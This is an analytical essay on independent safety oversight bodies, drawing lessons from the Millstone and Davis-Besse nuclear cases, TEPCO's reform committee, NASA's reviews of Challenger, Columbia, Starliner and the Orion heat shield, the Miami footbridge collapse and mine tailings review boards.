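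The company then hired an outside expert to assess its review board and considered bringing members in during outages. It also created a temporary panel of industry experts, with one member from the local community, to advise its top executives on the restart. Myers promised not to ask the NRC for permission to restart until the panel was comfortable, which came close to giving it stop authority. The NRC watched the plant closely for years afterwards. It reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations and was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with its organisational problems until 2009.

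### Millstone and the overseers its owner had to hire

A worker at Davis-Besse had also raised a concern about how completely the reactor lid had been cleaned, but the ombudsman responsible for such concerns apparently never processed it. A few years earlier, the treatment of employees who spoke up at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had become a scandal, and the NRC had made the owner hire outsiders to oversee its efforts to fix the problem.

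Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, a retrospective in the local newspaper The Day, says that the company punished workers who pointed out technical problems and rewarded those who kept quiet. The NRC had documented many of the faults but was slow to conclude that together they were serious, and it acted firmly only after pressure from politicians and the press. Unit 1 shut down in November 1995 and the other two early in 1996. In June 1996 the NRC put all three in a category that required a vote of the commissioners before any could restart.

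The NRC then issued two orders, each of which required the company to pay for a temporary review body.

| | Design checks | Treatment of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 14 August 1996 | 24 October 1996 |
| The company's task | Establish what each safety system had to do, and keep control of design changes | Resolve employees' safety concerns and prevent retaliation |
| The outsiders' task | Verify that this work was adequate | Oversee the company's plan and how it carried the plan out |
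| Purpose before a restart | Extra assurance that the company had found and corrected its design problems | Assurance that workers could report problems without fear |

The NRC staff later explained that the design check was meant to go beyond the company's own quality assurance and management oversight. This was a sensible precaution, since those functions had let the problems build up. The company had to correct its own faults while the outside overseers judged whether it had done so. The overseers were not there to redo the company's work or run its programmes.

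When the NRC (1996) announced the second order, it blamed the persistence of employees' complaints on the working environment and management failures, which its investigators had already identified. The overseers therefore had to be able to audit the company's investigations of those complaints, not just read its summaries. The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the firm. Splitting the choice this way was a compromise. A company that picks its own reviewers has a reason to pick lenient ones, but the NRC could reject a weak candidate.

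Little Harbor also had to give its views in public, and between May 1997 and January 1999 it held about a dozen open meetings near the plant with the NRC's staff and the company. Members of the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC), a citizens' body set up by Connecticut, attended such briefings. The firms that checked the design also reported at most of the NEAC's monthly meetings in 1997. A manager who wanted to soften a finding would have had to do so in front of the regulator and local residents.

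The overseers and the NRC assessed the employee concerns programme, through which workers could raise problems outside their normal chain of command. They also assessed what the NRC called a safety-conscious work environment, in which workers felt free to raise problems with anyone. Neither is easy to measure, because a rise in complaints may mean either that conditions are getting worse or that people have become less afraid to complain. The NRC judged performance over time, and it reviewed Little Harbor's evaluations alongside its own inspections.

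The company got what it wanted only in stages. When the commissioners met on 1 May 1998 to consider restarting Unit 3, the reactor had been idle for about 26 months. According to the NRC staff (NRC 1999), the commissioners agreed later that month that the treatment of employees had improved enough to support a restart, on condition that Little Harbor stay. They held a second meeting in June on the remaining issues, and the reactor restarted that summer.

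When the commissioners considered ending the order the following winter, Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, agreed with the staff that the company had kept up both the programme and the environment for seven months "with minimal involvement" from Little Harbor. This was better evidence than the company's acceptance of the consultants' recommendations, because a company may behave well only while overseers are present. The commissioners lifted the order early in 1999 but required the company to keep Little Harbor on for further oversight. The consultants returned for an audit, and the NRC made three inspections of its own.

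Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, after a meeting at which a member of the NEAC addressed the commissioners. Unit 1 never ran again.

Millstone is good evidence that reviewers paid by a company can still be effective. Little Harbor had no stop authority, but it reported to a regulator that did, and the company's reactors earned nothing during each month of delay. The company could not dismiss the consultants without breaching the order. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to them. The NRC was watching closely, the public was angry and the owner badly needed its reactors back, so managers might have changed a good deal without the consultants. Little Harbor also arrived after the problem was known, so Millstone offers little evidence on whether a similar body could find an unrecognised problem, as reviewers at Davis-Besse would have needed to do.

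### The British rule on rejecting advice

In Britain, the regulator has a part in the ordinary work of a company's review body. Condition 13 of the standard nuclear site licence requires every licensee to have a nuclear safety committee and to refer safety matters to it for advice. According to *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the committee must have one or more members who are independent of the licensee's operations, and at least one of them must attend each meeting. The regulator can also formally approve the committee's terms of reference, and the licensee then cannot change them without the regulator's agreement.

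The committee only advises, but the company must send the ONR a full and accurate record of each meeting within 14 days, including any advice the committee gave. The ONR can also demand copies of the documents that members considered. If the company intends to reject any of the advice, even in part, it must tell the ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. The company may get advice on urgent proposals by a quicker route, but under ONR guidance it must follow arrangements that the committee has already considered. Without that condition, managers could avoid the usual process by calling difficult proposals urgent.

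This rule deals with the last step, where managers hear the advice and carry on regardless. A manager who rejects the advice must justify the decision to an organisation that can stop the work. In the United States, the ACRS achieves a similar effect by publishing its advice. The British arrangement is more private, so the public depends on the regulator to read the minutes and object.

The rule would probably not have protected the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The company rejected no advice from its review board, so there would have been nothing to report. The regulator would have received minutes that mentioned a leak, but the NRC's inspectors already knew about it. A duty to explain a rejection is useful only when somebody has given the right advice. It may also lead a committee and a company to agree on milder wording beforehand to avoid a formal rejection. Requiring a single independent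 member at each meeting is a weak protection against this, because one outsider among colleagues who know each other can easily be isolated.

### The committee at the owner of Fukushima Daiichi

In September 2012, eighteen months after three of its reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) set up a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee. The committee advised the board of directors and monitored a task force of TEPCO staff carrying out the reforms. Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform* reported that it would meet every two months. Its members were unusually independent-minded for company advisers. World Nuclear News' *Tepco launches reformation* reported that the first members included Dale Klein, a former chairman of the NRC, and Masafumi Sakurai, who had served on the Japanese parliament's investigation of the accident.

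Klein, who became chairman, criticised the company in public. In December 2012 he said that the committee had at first found it difficult to get accurate and transparent information from TEPCO (Claims Journal, 2012). He added that the company had not been taking responsibility for the accident but now was, and that it still underestimated how hard it would be to change. The following August he urged TEPCO to speed up its reforms and criticised how it had disclosed information about contaminated water at the site, according to *Committee Criticises Tepco On Safety Reforms And Communications* (Dalton, 2013).

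Some of the advice led to visible changes. Klein wanted people whose only job was to clean up the wrecked plant, and Eco-Business' *Tepco advisers urge separate entity to decommission plant* reported the advisers' view that an organisation separate from TEPCO would do it better. In 2014 TEPCO created a dedicated clean-up company, as Klein wanted, but kept it as a division of TEPCO rather than making it separate.

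In January 2019 the committee reviewed TEPCO's self-assessment and made recommendations on governance, training, communication, safety culture and internal oversight. At its next meeting it examined what the company had done about them, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment* reported that the committee was favourable overall and found that TEPCO had made significant progress towards a stronger safety culture.

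In 2021, Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of serious security lapses, including a worker who had entered the control room on a colleague's pass. The ban lasted until the end of 2023. Security was not the committee's main subject, and a company can improve in one area while failing in another. But TEPCO most wanted to apply the lessons of Fukushima at this plant, and a review that starts from a company's assessment of itself can easily miss problems the company has not noticed. The lapses are a reason to treat the committee's earlier verdict with caution.

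On 27 August 2026, TEPCO's directors voted to disband the committee at the end of September. In *Disbandment of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee* (2026), TEPCO thanked the members for a "monumental contribution" and announced that the committee had fulfilled its role, but did not list which recommendations the company had carried out. TEPCO's directors made the decision themselves, whereas at Millstone the regulator decided when the company no longer needed its overseers, after watching it manage for seven months largely without them.

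## What did NASA learn from its internal safety bodies?

No outside regulator decides whether NASA's astronauts may fly, so NASA's reviewers can only try to persuade the agency's own managers. The reviewers at Millstone, by contrast, could rely on a regulator that kept the reactors shut.

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters because the joint's rubber O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against the launch in a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Marshall officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers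 Commission) reported that nobody had thought to invite a safety or quality engineer to the call. The team that managed the countdown had no safety representative either.

### The safety bodies before Challenger

NASA had many people whose job was to check safety. The Rogers Commission described several groups, which differed in what they could see and whom they answered to.

| Body | What it could see | Whom it answered to |
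|---|---|---|
| Chief Engineer's staff at headquarters | Little of the shuttle: of 20 people, one gave its reliability and quality 25% of his time and another 10% | NASA's Administrator |
| Marshall's reliability and quality office | The boosters' test and flight data | The director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware |
| Kennedy Space Center's safety and quality offices | The preparation of each shuttle for launch | Mostly the supervisors responsible for that preparation |
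| Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, 1974–81 | Hazards to the crew from any part of the shuttle | The shuttle programme's managers |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, from 1967 | All of NASA's programmes, in outline | NASA's Administrator |

Marshall's quality office was best placed to spot the O-ring problem, but nobody had assembled the figures. O-rings in the joints between booster segments were damaged or let gas past on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Wiley Bunn, who ran the office, told the commission that once someone assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

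A simple graph might also have shown the probable cause, which was the higher pressure used in leak tests. Workers tested each joint with pressurised gas, and they had doubled the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. This sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, giving hot gas a direct path to them. In 1985 Marshall's managers told Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at headquarters, that the higher pressure was the remedy.

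The safety engineers at Johnson Space Center, which ran the whole shuttle programme, couldn't have corrected him. In 1983 Johnson's own safety director had proposed that Marshall stop reporting most of its problems to the programme's managers, to streamline paperwork now that the shuttle was supposedly past its test phase. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to Johnson's safety office. Marshall also placed a formal constraint, a warning serious enough to justify not flying, on six launches and told nobody outside the centre.

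The Crew Safety Panel might have carried such news between the centres. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA had meant it to last only through the shuttle's development and test flights. It had effectively stopped work by 1980, and when its first chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that did not take over its members or duties. The Rogers Commission thought the panel might have identified the kinds of problems that destroyed Challenger if it had survived. That is possible but far from certain, because ten of its fourteen members came from Johnson and only one from Marshall, and a board chaired by the manager in charge of the shuttle had to approve its recommendations. Still, its end left the programme with no central place to discuss flight safety.

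The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was much more independent. Congress had created it by law after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and at most four of its nine members could come from NASA. The panel had followed the shuttle since 1971 but came to focus on management, and the commission found no sign that it had examined the booster joints or their problems in flight. The commission did not blame the panel, because nine part-time advisers could not inspect every component. It wanted a strong central safety office and a new working-level panel for shuttle operations only.

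### The panel that oversaw the new boosters

The Rogers Commission did not trust NASA to redesign the boosters alone. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the Commission's request that the Administrator ask the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, to form an independent oversight committee. By NASA's summary, the panel was to evaluate the requirements for certifying the new booster and oversee its design and tests. Guyford Stever, a physicist who had been science adviser to two presidents, chaired it.

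The panel began work while the engineers could still change their plans. It sent its first interim report to NASA's Administrator, James Fletcher, on 1 August 1986, six months after the accident (National Research Council, 1986). *Collected reports of the Panel on Technical Evaluation of NASA's Redesign* (Stever, 1988) contains all eight of the panel's reports.

Much of the argument was about how closely a ground test had to resemble a launch. The Rogers Commission had asked NASA to consider firing the boosters upright, as they fly. NASA decided to keep firing them on their sides, arguing that this position put more strain on the joint that had failed. But a booster lying on a stand does not undergo the bending and shaking of lift-off, and the panel wanted the tests to include those forces. NASA built a second horizontal stand that could apply them.

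The panel also pressed for tests on boosters with deliberate defects. Engineers assemble a test booster carefully, so its insulation will probably keep the hot gas away from the O-rings. If it does, a successful firing doesn't test whether the O-rings can hold back the gas. In August 1988 Thiokol fired a full-size booster with flaws cut into its joints to let the gas through, and the seals held.

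By then the joint had a third O-ring, a metal lip to stop it from opening under pressure, heaters, and bonded insulation in place of the putty. The tests had also found a fault nobody was looking for when part of a redesigned nozzle broke up during a firing in December 1987, so NASA switched to a different design. NASA had hoped to fly again in February 1988 but did not until 29 September. Shortly before the launch, the panel told Fletcher that some risk remained, that NASA had to judge whether it was acceptable, and that the panel had no grounds to object.

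Legally, the panel could only advise. But a presidential commission had asked for it, it reported to Fletcher, the head of the agency, rather than to Marshall, and its members did not depend on NASA for their careers. The shuttle was already grounded, so Fletcher would have found it very hard to launch over a written objection. Like the overseers at Millstone, the panel also started with a problem everybody already knew about.

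### Why Columbia's safety offices did not help

In 1986, NASA responded to the criticism of its permanent safety staff by creating a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the Administrator. On the organisation chart, the office was independent of the shuttle's managers.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Engineers who saw film of the impact wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the shuttle's managers stopped the request. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam and accepted the managers' analysis. A safety official at headquarters asked about the request for photographs, but his office left the matter to the managers.

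The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, under the retired admiral Harold Gehman, reported that August. It found that the independence of the safety offices was hollow for practical reasons. The shuttle programme paid for most of the safety work at the centres, so the managers under review controlled the reviewers' budget. The headquarters office set policy but had no direct authority over safety staff at the centres. And the safety offices had too few engineers to do their own analysis, so they had to use the programme's. They had some managerial independence, but little technical or financial independence. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already explained NASA's earlier failures by its safety bodies' mixture of autonomy and interdependence.)

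The programme also decided when to waive its own requirements. The board counted 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers that let 3,233 of them fly without meeting the requirements, and it had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

The board looked for organisations that handled such risks better, and one of its examples was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The Navy created it in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what allows the crew to surface if some gets in. Within that scope, shipyards must keep objective evidence, such as test results, that each part meets its requirements, and the Navy rarely grants exceptions.

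The Navy also divides authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has found acceptable, so a manager who is running late can't relax a requirement to catch up. A third office checks that the shipyard has done the work correctly.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. This record is impressive, though submarines improved in many other ways over those decades. The comparison with the shuttle is also imperfect. The Navy builds many similar submarines and can test each at sea in stages, while NASA had a small fleet of experimental vehicles, and some of their hazards appeared only in flight. NASA would have struggled to refuse most waivers without grounding the shuttle for good.

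### What NASA built, and how a dissent now travels

The board told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and for approving or refusing every waiver, but not for schedule or cost. Headquarters was to fund it directly. In 2005 NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. In 2006 NASA moved most of it to the engineering departments of its centres. The agency now has three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

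The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which opened at Langley Research Center in Virginia in 2003, addressed the shortage of independent analysis. Any NASA employee can ask it to examine a problem. The centre has its own money and can run tests and calculations without relying on the programme's figures. It assembles teams from across NASA, industry and universities, which helps when a project's staff have convinced themselves of something untrue, but helps less when the whole profession shares the mistake.

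Under NASA's management rules, an engineer who disagrees with a decision can accept it, record the disagreement but support the decision, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The case then goes to the next level of project management and of the technical authority at the same time. If those officials cannot settle it, the case can go as high as the Administrator.

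When a decision leaves people in danger, NASA's rules require the technical authorities to agree that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits, the astronauts or their representatives to consent to take it, and the programme manager to formally accept it. This is a stronger check than the concurrence used in British nuclear companies, where the manager can go ahead without the reviewers' agreement. But all of these people work for the Administrator, who can overrule any of them.

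In June 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the second shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster over the objections of the agency's chief engineer and head of safety. Both recorded that they were against launching because foam might still break off a part of the fuel tank that engineers had not yet redesigned. They did not try to block the launch, since the crew could wait on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, though that does not show who was right about the foam. Unlike the objections to launching Challenger in 1986, theirs reached the top of NASA before the launch.

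### Starliner in 2024

The next test was Boeing's Starliner, a spacecraft that NASA did not own. In 2014 NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules for carrying astronauts to the space station. It wanted two companies so that it could still fly if one had trouble. Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them, and the capsule docked.

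NASA had seen the danger before the crewed flight. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had suggested that the thrusters might exceed the temperatures for which Boeing had qualified them. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that NASA's investigators later concluded that the agency had accepted the risk of more failures without resolving the heat problem, and so had misjudged how severe it was.

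Earlier reviews had not prevented this. After the first flight, NASA announced that an independent team had found organisational as well as technical faults, and Boeing promised to strengthen its engineering board. But Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, said investigators of the first two flights had often stopped before finding the cause, treating a symptom or accepting a failure as unexplained.

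While the crew was in orbit, engineers found that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled in the heat and blocked the propellant, but they could not predict how much use the thrusters would survive on the way home. Boeing publicly expressed confidence in the capsule. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reported that NASA's leaders decided on 24 August to bring it back empty, and that officials called the decision unanimous. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

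This was the opposite of what happened with Challenger and Columbia. The managers did not know whether the vehicle was safe, so they gave up the goal of the flight, at great cost and to Boeing's embarrassment. Starliner landed without serious trouble, but that doesn't make the decision wrong. During the descent, a different type of thruster failed in the crew capsule. Officials said that night that a spare had prevented any loss of performance, and the investigators later added that a crew would have died if the spare had failed too.

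How NASA reached the decision is more worrying. In February 2025 it chartered an independent investigation team, which finished its report that November and drew on 66 interviews for its organisational findings. Interviewees recalled yelling in the meetings, though the programme's manager, Steve Stich, had told reporters in 2024 that he would not describe the meetings that way. One interviewee compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA's engineers had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had also been expected to show that a launch was unsafe in 1986.

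*Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (SpaceQ, 2026) reproduces findings that NASA's commercial crew office, its space station office and Boeing had overlapping roles, which made it unclear who had the authority to decide. NASA teams outside the crew office felt excluded from critical decisions, while the crew office felt overwhelmed by their advice. Staff saw the leaders of the crew office and Boeing as too willing to take risks and dismissive of dissent. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, had said in August 2024 that he was trying to combat "organizational silence". He and other officials also said that nobody had formally dissented because there was not yet a decision to dissent from. A formal dissent process does little to help an engineer who is worried about where a discussion is heading when there is no proposal to oppose.

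The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said NASA could have declared a mishap, or what it calls a high-visibility close call, soon after Starliner docked. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reported that this would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said that without that declaration, nobody was sure for far too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions.

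Isaacman published a redacted version of the investigation report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. The investigators identified three root causes: NASA's wish to have two companies flying, which NASA admitted had influenced engineering decisions; its hands-off approach to the contract, which left it knowing too little about the spacecraft; and poor systems engineering at Boeing. They also found that the launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so that over five years the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Staff worked as if a launch were always near and grew tired.

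The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, gave an example of the first cause. NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator but did not use that right, so it could not fully analyse failures in the simulations. It also found that ambiguous rules contributed to NASA taking 21 months to classify the mishap.

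Isaacman said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the faults, qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. NASA and Boeing had already agreed that the next flight would carry only cargo. He also promised "leadership accountability", but gave few details when reporters asked what that meant. He deserves some credit for his candour, though it was easier for him than it would have been for the people in charge in 2024. Interviews after a bad flight tend to bring out grievances, and people remember their doubts more clearly once others agree with them, but the findings about missing data and unclear authority do not depend on anyone's memory.

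### The Orion heat shield

While engineers argued about Starliner, NASA was also deciding whether its Orion capsule could bring a crew back from the Moon. Orion had flown around the Moon without a crew in late 2022, on the Artemis I mission. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away evenly during re-entry, but pieces broke off in more than 100 places. The public learned how serious the damage was only when NASA's Inspector General published photographs almost a year and a half later.

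In April 2024 NASA appointed an independent review team to assess its engineers' investigation. Paul Hill, a former head of mission operations and a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, led the team. The engineers found that the Avcoat had cracked because it was not permeable enough to release the gas that built up inside it. When NASA announced the decision to fly, it said that it had established the cause with the review team. This suggests that the reviewers helped with some of the work they were judging.

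*Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that NASA considered sending the Artemis II crew only into Earth orbit, flying around the Moon again without a crew, or using the capsule intended for Artemis III, which had permeable Avcoat. In December 2024 it decided to keep the existing shield and have the capsule return on a steeper descent, which would cut the main period of heating from 14 minutes to 8 and give gas less time to build up. Amit Kshatriya, now NASA's associate administrator, explained that exchanging the capsules would have required too many modifications, because only the Artemis III capsule could dock with another spacecraft. He also said that NASA was trying to move as quickly as it could, so schedule played some part in the choice, as critics suspected.

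Two of Hill's reviewers at first felt strongly that the shield was not good enough to fly. According to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, Hill said that the depth of NASA's testing and the openness of its engineers persuaded them, and that the team argued over the report sentence by sentence until everyone agreed. The two reviewers' early opposition makes the unanimous report more convincing. But NASA published the report with heavy redactions, so outsiders couldn't check which evidence had changed the reviewers' minds.

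Two former astronauts with expertise in heat shields remained unhappy. Danny Olivas had sat in on the review team's meetings and still had questions, some about pieces that broke off early in the re-entry. Charles Camarda, who had spent two decades working on thermal protection, had been refused close access and had criticised NASA in public. In January 2026 Isaacman invited both to question the engineers for more than three hours, with two reporters present. He told them at the start that he had already accepted the decision to fly, so they had little chance of changing the outcome.

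The engineers presented tests that they called "What if we're wrong". They assumed that large pieces of the shield would come away completely, so they exposed the structure underneath to intense heat for up to ten minutes. The structure stayed sound, which suggested that the crew would survive. This approach guards well against the danger of shared assumptions, because the conclusion does not depend on whether the engineers understood the cracking correctly.

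Olivas changed his mind and said he would now fly on Orion, though he still said it had a "deviant heat shield" in a January interview reported by KEYT. Camarda objected to flying what he considered the worst version of the shield and hoping that a workaround would save it. Berger thought Camarda had softened by the end of the meeting, but Camarda denied it. In remarks quoted in Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, Camarda said he had watched NASA repeat the reasoning that led to the shuttle accidents.

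Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts and splashed down safely on 10 April. An Ars Technica article, *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), reported on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's review of the results. Inspectors had found about nine places where charred material broke off, against more than 100 on Artemis I. Hill presented the findings for the panel and called the shield's condition "highly satisfying". He had led the review that supported the decision, so another member would have been a better choice to announce its success.

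The safe landing alone is weak evidence that NASA was right. A shield with a one in twenty chance of killing the crew would still usually bring them home, and the shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident. The number of damaged places is better evidence, because the engineers predicted before the flight that a shorter period of heating would reduce the cracking, and it did. The reduced cracking does not resolve Camarda's other complaint, that NASA should not have needed a workaround. The steeper descent also cut the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere, from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left less room to avoid bad weather at the landing site. NASA is using more permeable Avcoat for Artemis III, and its engineers said in January that they would have designed the Artemis II shield that way if they had known earlier what they know now.

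## What do bridges, mine dams, refineries and aircraft show?

NASA's reviewers and the managers they review work for the same government. In private industry, the company under review often hires and pays its own reviewers, even when a regulator requires the review. The arrangements for bridges, mine dams, refineries and aircraft differ mainly in who the reviewers are and what they can withhold.

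| Arrangement | Who reviews | Who pays | What the reviewer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent design check (bridges) | A second engineering firm | The designer or its client | A signed certificate |
| Independent tailings review board (mine dams) | Senior outside engineers, for as long as the dam needs them | The mining company | Nothing, because it only advises |
| BP's safety panel and monitor (refineries) | Outside experts | BP | Nothing, but the panel published its findings |
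| Delegated certification (aircraft) | The manufacturer's employees, acting for the regulator | The manufacturer | Approval of a design or an aircraft |

### Bridges: a check at half the price

Between June 1970 and November 1971, three steel bridges collapsed during construction, at Milford Haven in Wales, Melbourne in Australia and Koblenz in West Germany. The collapses killed more than 50 people. All three bridges had box girders, which are hollow beams made of thin steel plates. In Melbourne, the two halves of a span did not line up, so engineers put concrete blocks on the higher half to press it down, and the steel buckled. The span fell while workers were removing bolts to flatten the buckle, and 35 people died.

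A British committee under the physicist Alec Merrison wanted independent engineers to check both a bridge's finished design and the contractor's method of building it. The method matters because a half-built bridge may have to carry loads in ways the finished one never will. Britain has since required a separate firm to check the most complex road bridges.

Florida had a similar rule when Florida International University commissioned a concrete footbridge over an eight-lane road in Miami. The state's manual required a firm with no other part in the project to check unusual designs. The checker had to use different software and methods from the designer's, a sensible precaution against both making the same mistake. On 15 March 2018, before the bridge was finished, its 174-foot main span fell onto the road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles.

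The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the collapse on calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. It listed the inadequate check by a second firm, Louis Berger, as a contributing cause. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019) traces that check from the first bid to the final signature.

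FIGG had planned for another of its own offices to do the check and had not budgeted for an outside firm. In June 2016 Florida's transport department told FIGG it had to use one. Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort, but the next day it agreed to do the same work for $61,000. It also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

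The Louis Berger engineer then modelled the finished bridge as a single structure. He did not analyse the stages of construction, although the standards in his firm's contract required it. He also did not analyse the joints where the diagonal members met the deck. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it had not been agreed with FIGG. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had revised the contract to leave out the joints.

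One of those joints failed while the span was standing alone on its supports, a stage the checker had never modelled. But leaving out the joints was probably the worse omission. FIGG's four computer models gave very different forces on the joints. The model of the finished bridge gave the largest forces at the two ends of the main span, where the failure began, but FIGG used lower figures from other models. So checking the joints might have revealed the weak one even if the checker had modelled only the finished bridge.

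FIGG also overestimated how much force the joint could resist. Under the design code, and with the values FIGG chose, the joint's resistance to sliding was 0.9 × (*A* × *f* + *P*), where *A* is the area of steel crossing the joint, *f* is the strength of that steel and *P* is the force pressing the two surfaces together. FIGG multiplied *P* by 1.25. The Federal Highway Administration thought 1.0 was the highest justifiable multiplier and recommended 0.9, because a designer should not count on more pressing force than will be there. A second engineer who analyzed the joint independently would have had a good chance of noticing both errors.

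Louis Berger was not qualified for this work either. Florida required a firm checking complex concrete bridges to employ at least three engineers, each with five years' experience designing them. The state had rejected Louis Berger's application in 2013, but because of a data error its website listed the firm as qualified. Louis Berger pointed FIGG to the website, and FIGG did not ask for the official letter of qualification. The transport department did not check its own records when it received Louis Berger's certificates.

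The department had also let FIGG submit nearly finished plans without the checker's documents, which should have included a list of every comment and FIGG's reply. Louis Berger later certified that the plans met all requirements, and the department accepted the signature. In November 2017 the department asked for the review documents and acknowledged receiving them, but did not act on the gaps. Because everyone could point to a completed check, there was little reason to ask what Louis Berger had calculated.

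The design team had a last chance to get a second opinion when the joint cracked. By the day of the collapse, some cracks were more than 40 times as wide as engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG decided to tighten the steel rods inside the diagonal member again. This would press the joint together, but because the member sloped at only about 32 degrees, it would also push the joint sideways with about 1.6 times that force.

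FIGG argued that it was only returning the bridge to an earlier condition and that this needed no new check. The NTSB disagreed, because the supports had changed and the joint had already shifted. The firm supervising construction later said that people at a meeting on the morning of the collapse had asked for a peer review before the work went ahead. Workers tightened the rods with the road open below. As at Melbourne, the span fell during an improvised repair that no independent engineer had checked.

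According to Equipment World's *NTSB*, FIGG's side instead blamed the collapse on the builders' failure to roughen the concrete surfaces at the joint, citing tests by the consultants WJE. The NTSB agreed that nobody had roughened them, but still held that the joint had far too little steel. If WJE were right, a better design check would have helped less, because a checker who works from drawings cannot see how workers prepare the concrete.

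The NTSB asked Florida to require checkers to calculate the forces in every joint and to prove their qualifications before certifying a design. These changes are useful, but the state already required the checker to analyse the construction stages, and the checker did not do it. Neither change stops a designer from bargaining down the price of the review of its own work.

### Mine dams: a board for the life of the dam

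Mining companies store tailings, the ground-up rock and water left after a mine extracts its metal or fuel, behind dams that they may keep raising for decades as the waste accumulates. An independent tailings review board, a small standing body of senior engineers, advises the company throughout this time, whereas a bridge check ends when the bridge is built.

On 4 August 2014 a tailings dam failed at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia, sending water and tailings into nearby lakes, though nobody died. The dam stood on clay left by an ancient glacial lake, and its designers had not recognised how weak the clay would become as the load grew. According to a summary by the campaign group Save the Boundary Waters (2015), the clay gave way without warning, so instruments and inspections were little help unless someone had first questioned what lay under the dam.

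The province appointed three engineers to investigate, with Norbert Morgenstern of the University of Alberta as chair. Among other measures, the panel recommended that mines use review boards more. It also said that no rate of failure was tolerable for tailings dams, and wanted companies to store less water with the waste so that a failure would do less damage. British Columbia then revised its mining code.

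*Geotechnical Risk, Regulation, and Public Policy* (Morgenstern, 2018) gives Morgenstern's view of what review boards can and cannot do. His best example is Alberta's oil sands industry, where companies began using boards early. When outside experts first reviewed a dam called Tar Island Dyke, they were concerned about movement in its foundations and recommended slower construction. Engineers in the industry later recalled that the review had made it easier for them to get money for instruments to monitor the ground. So a review can help employees who already know what is needed but cannot get their managers to pay for it.

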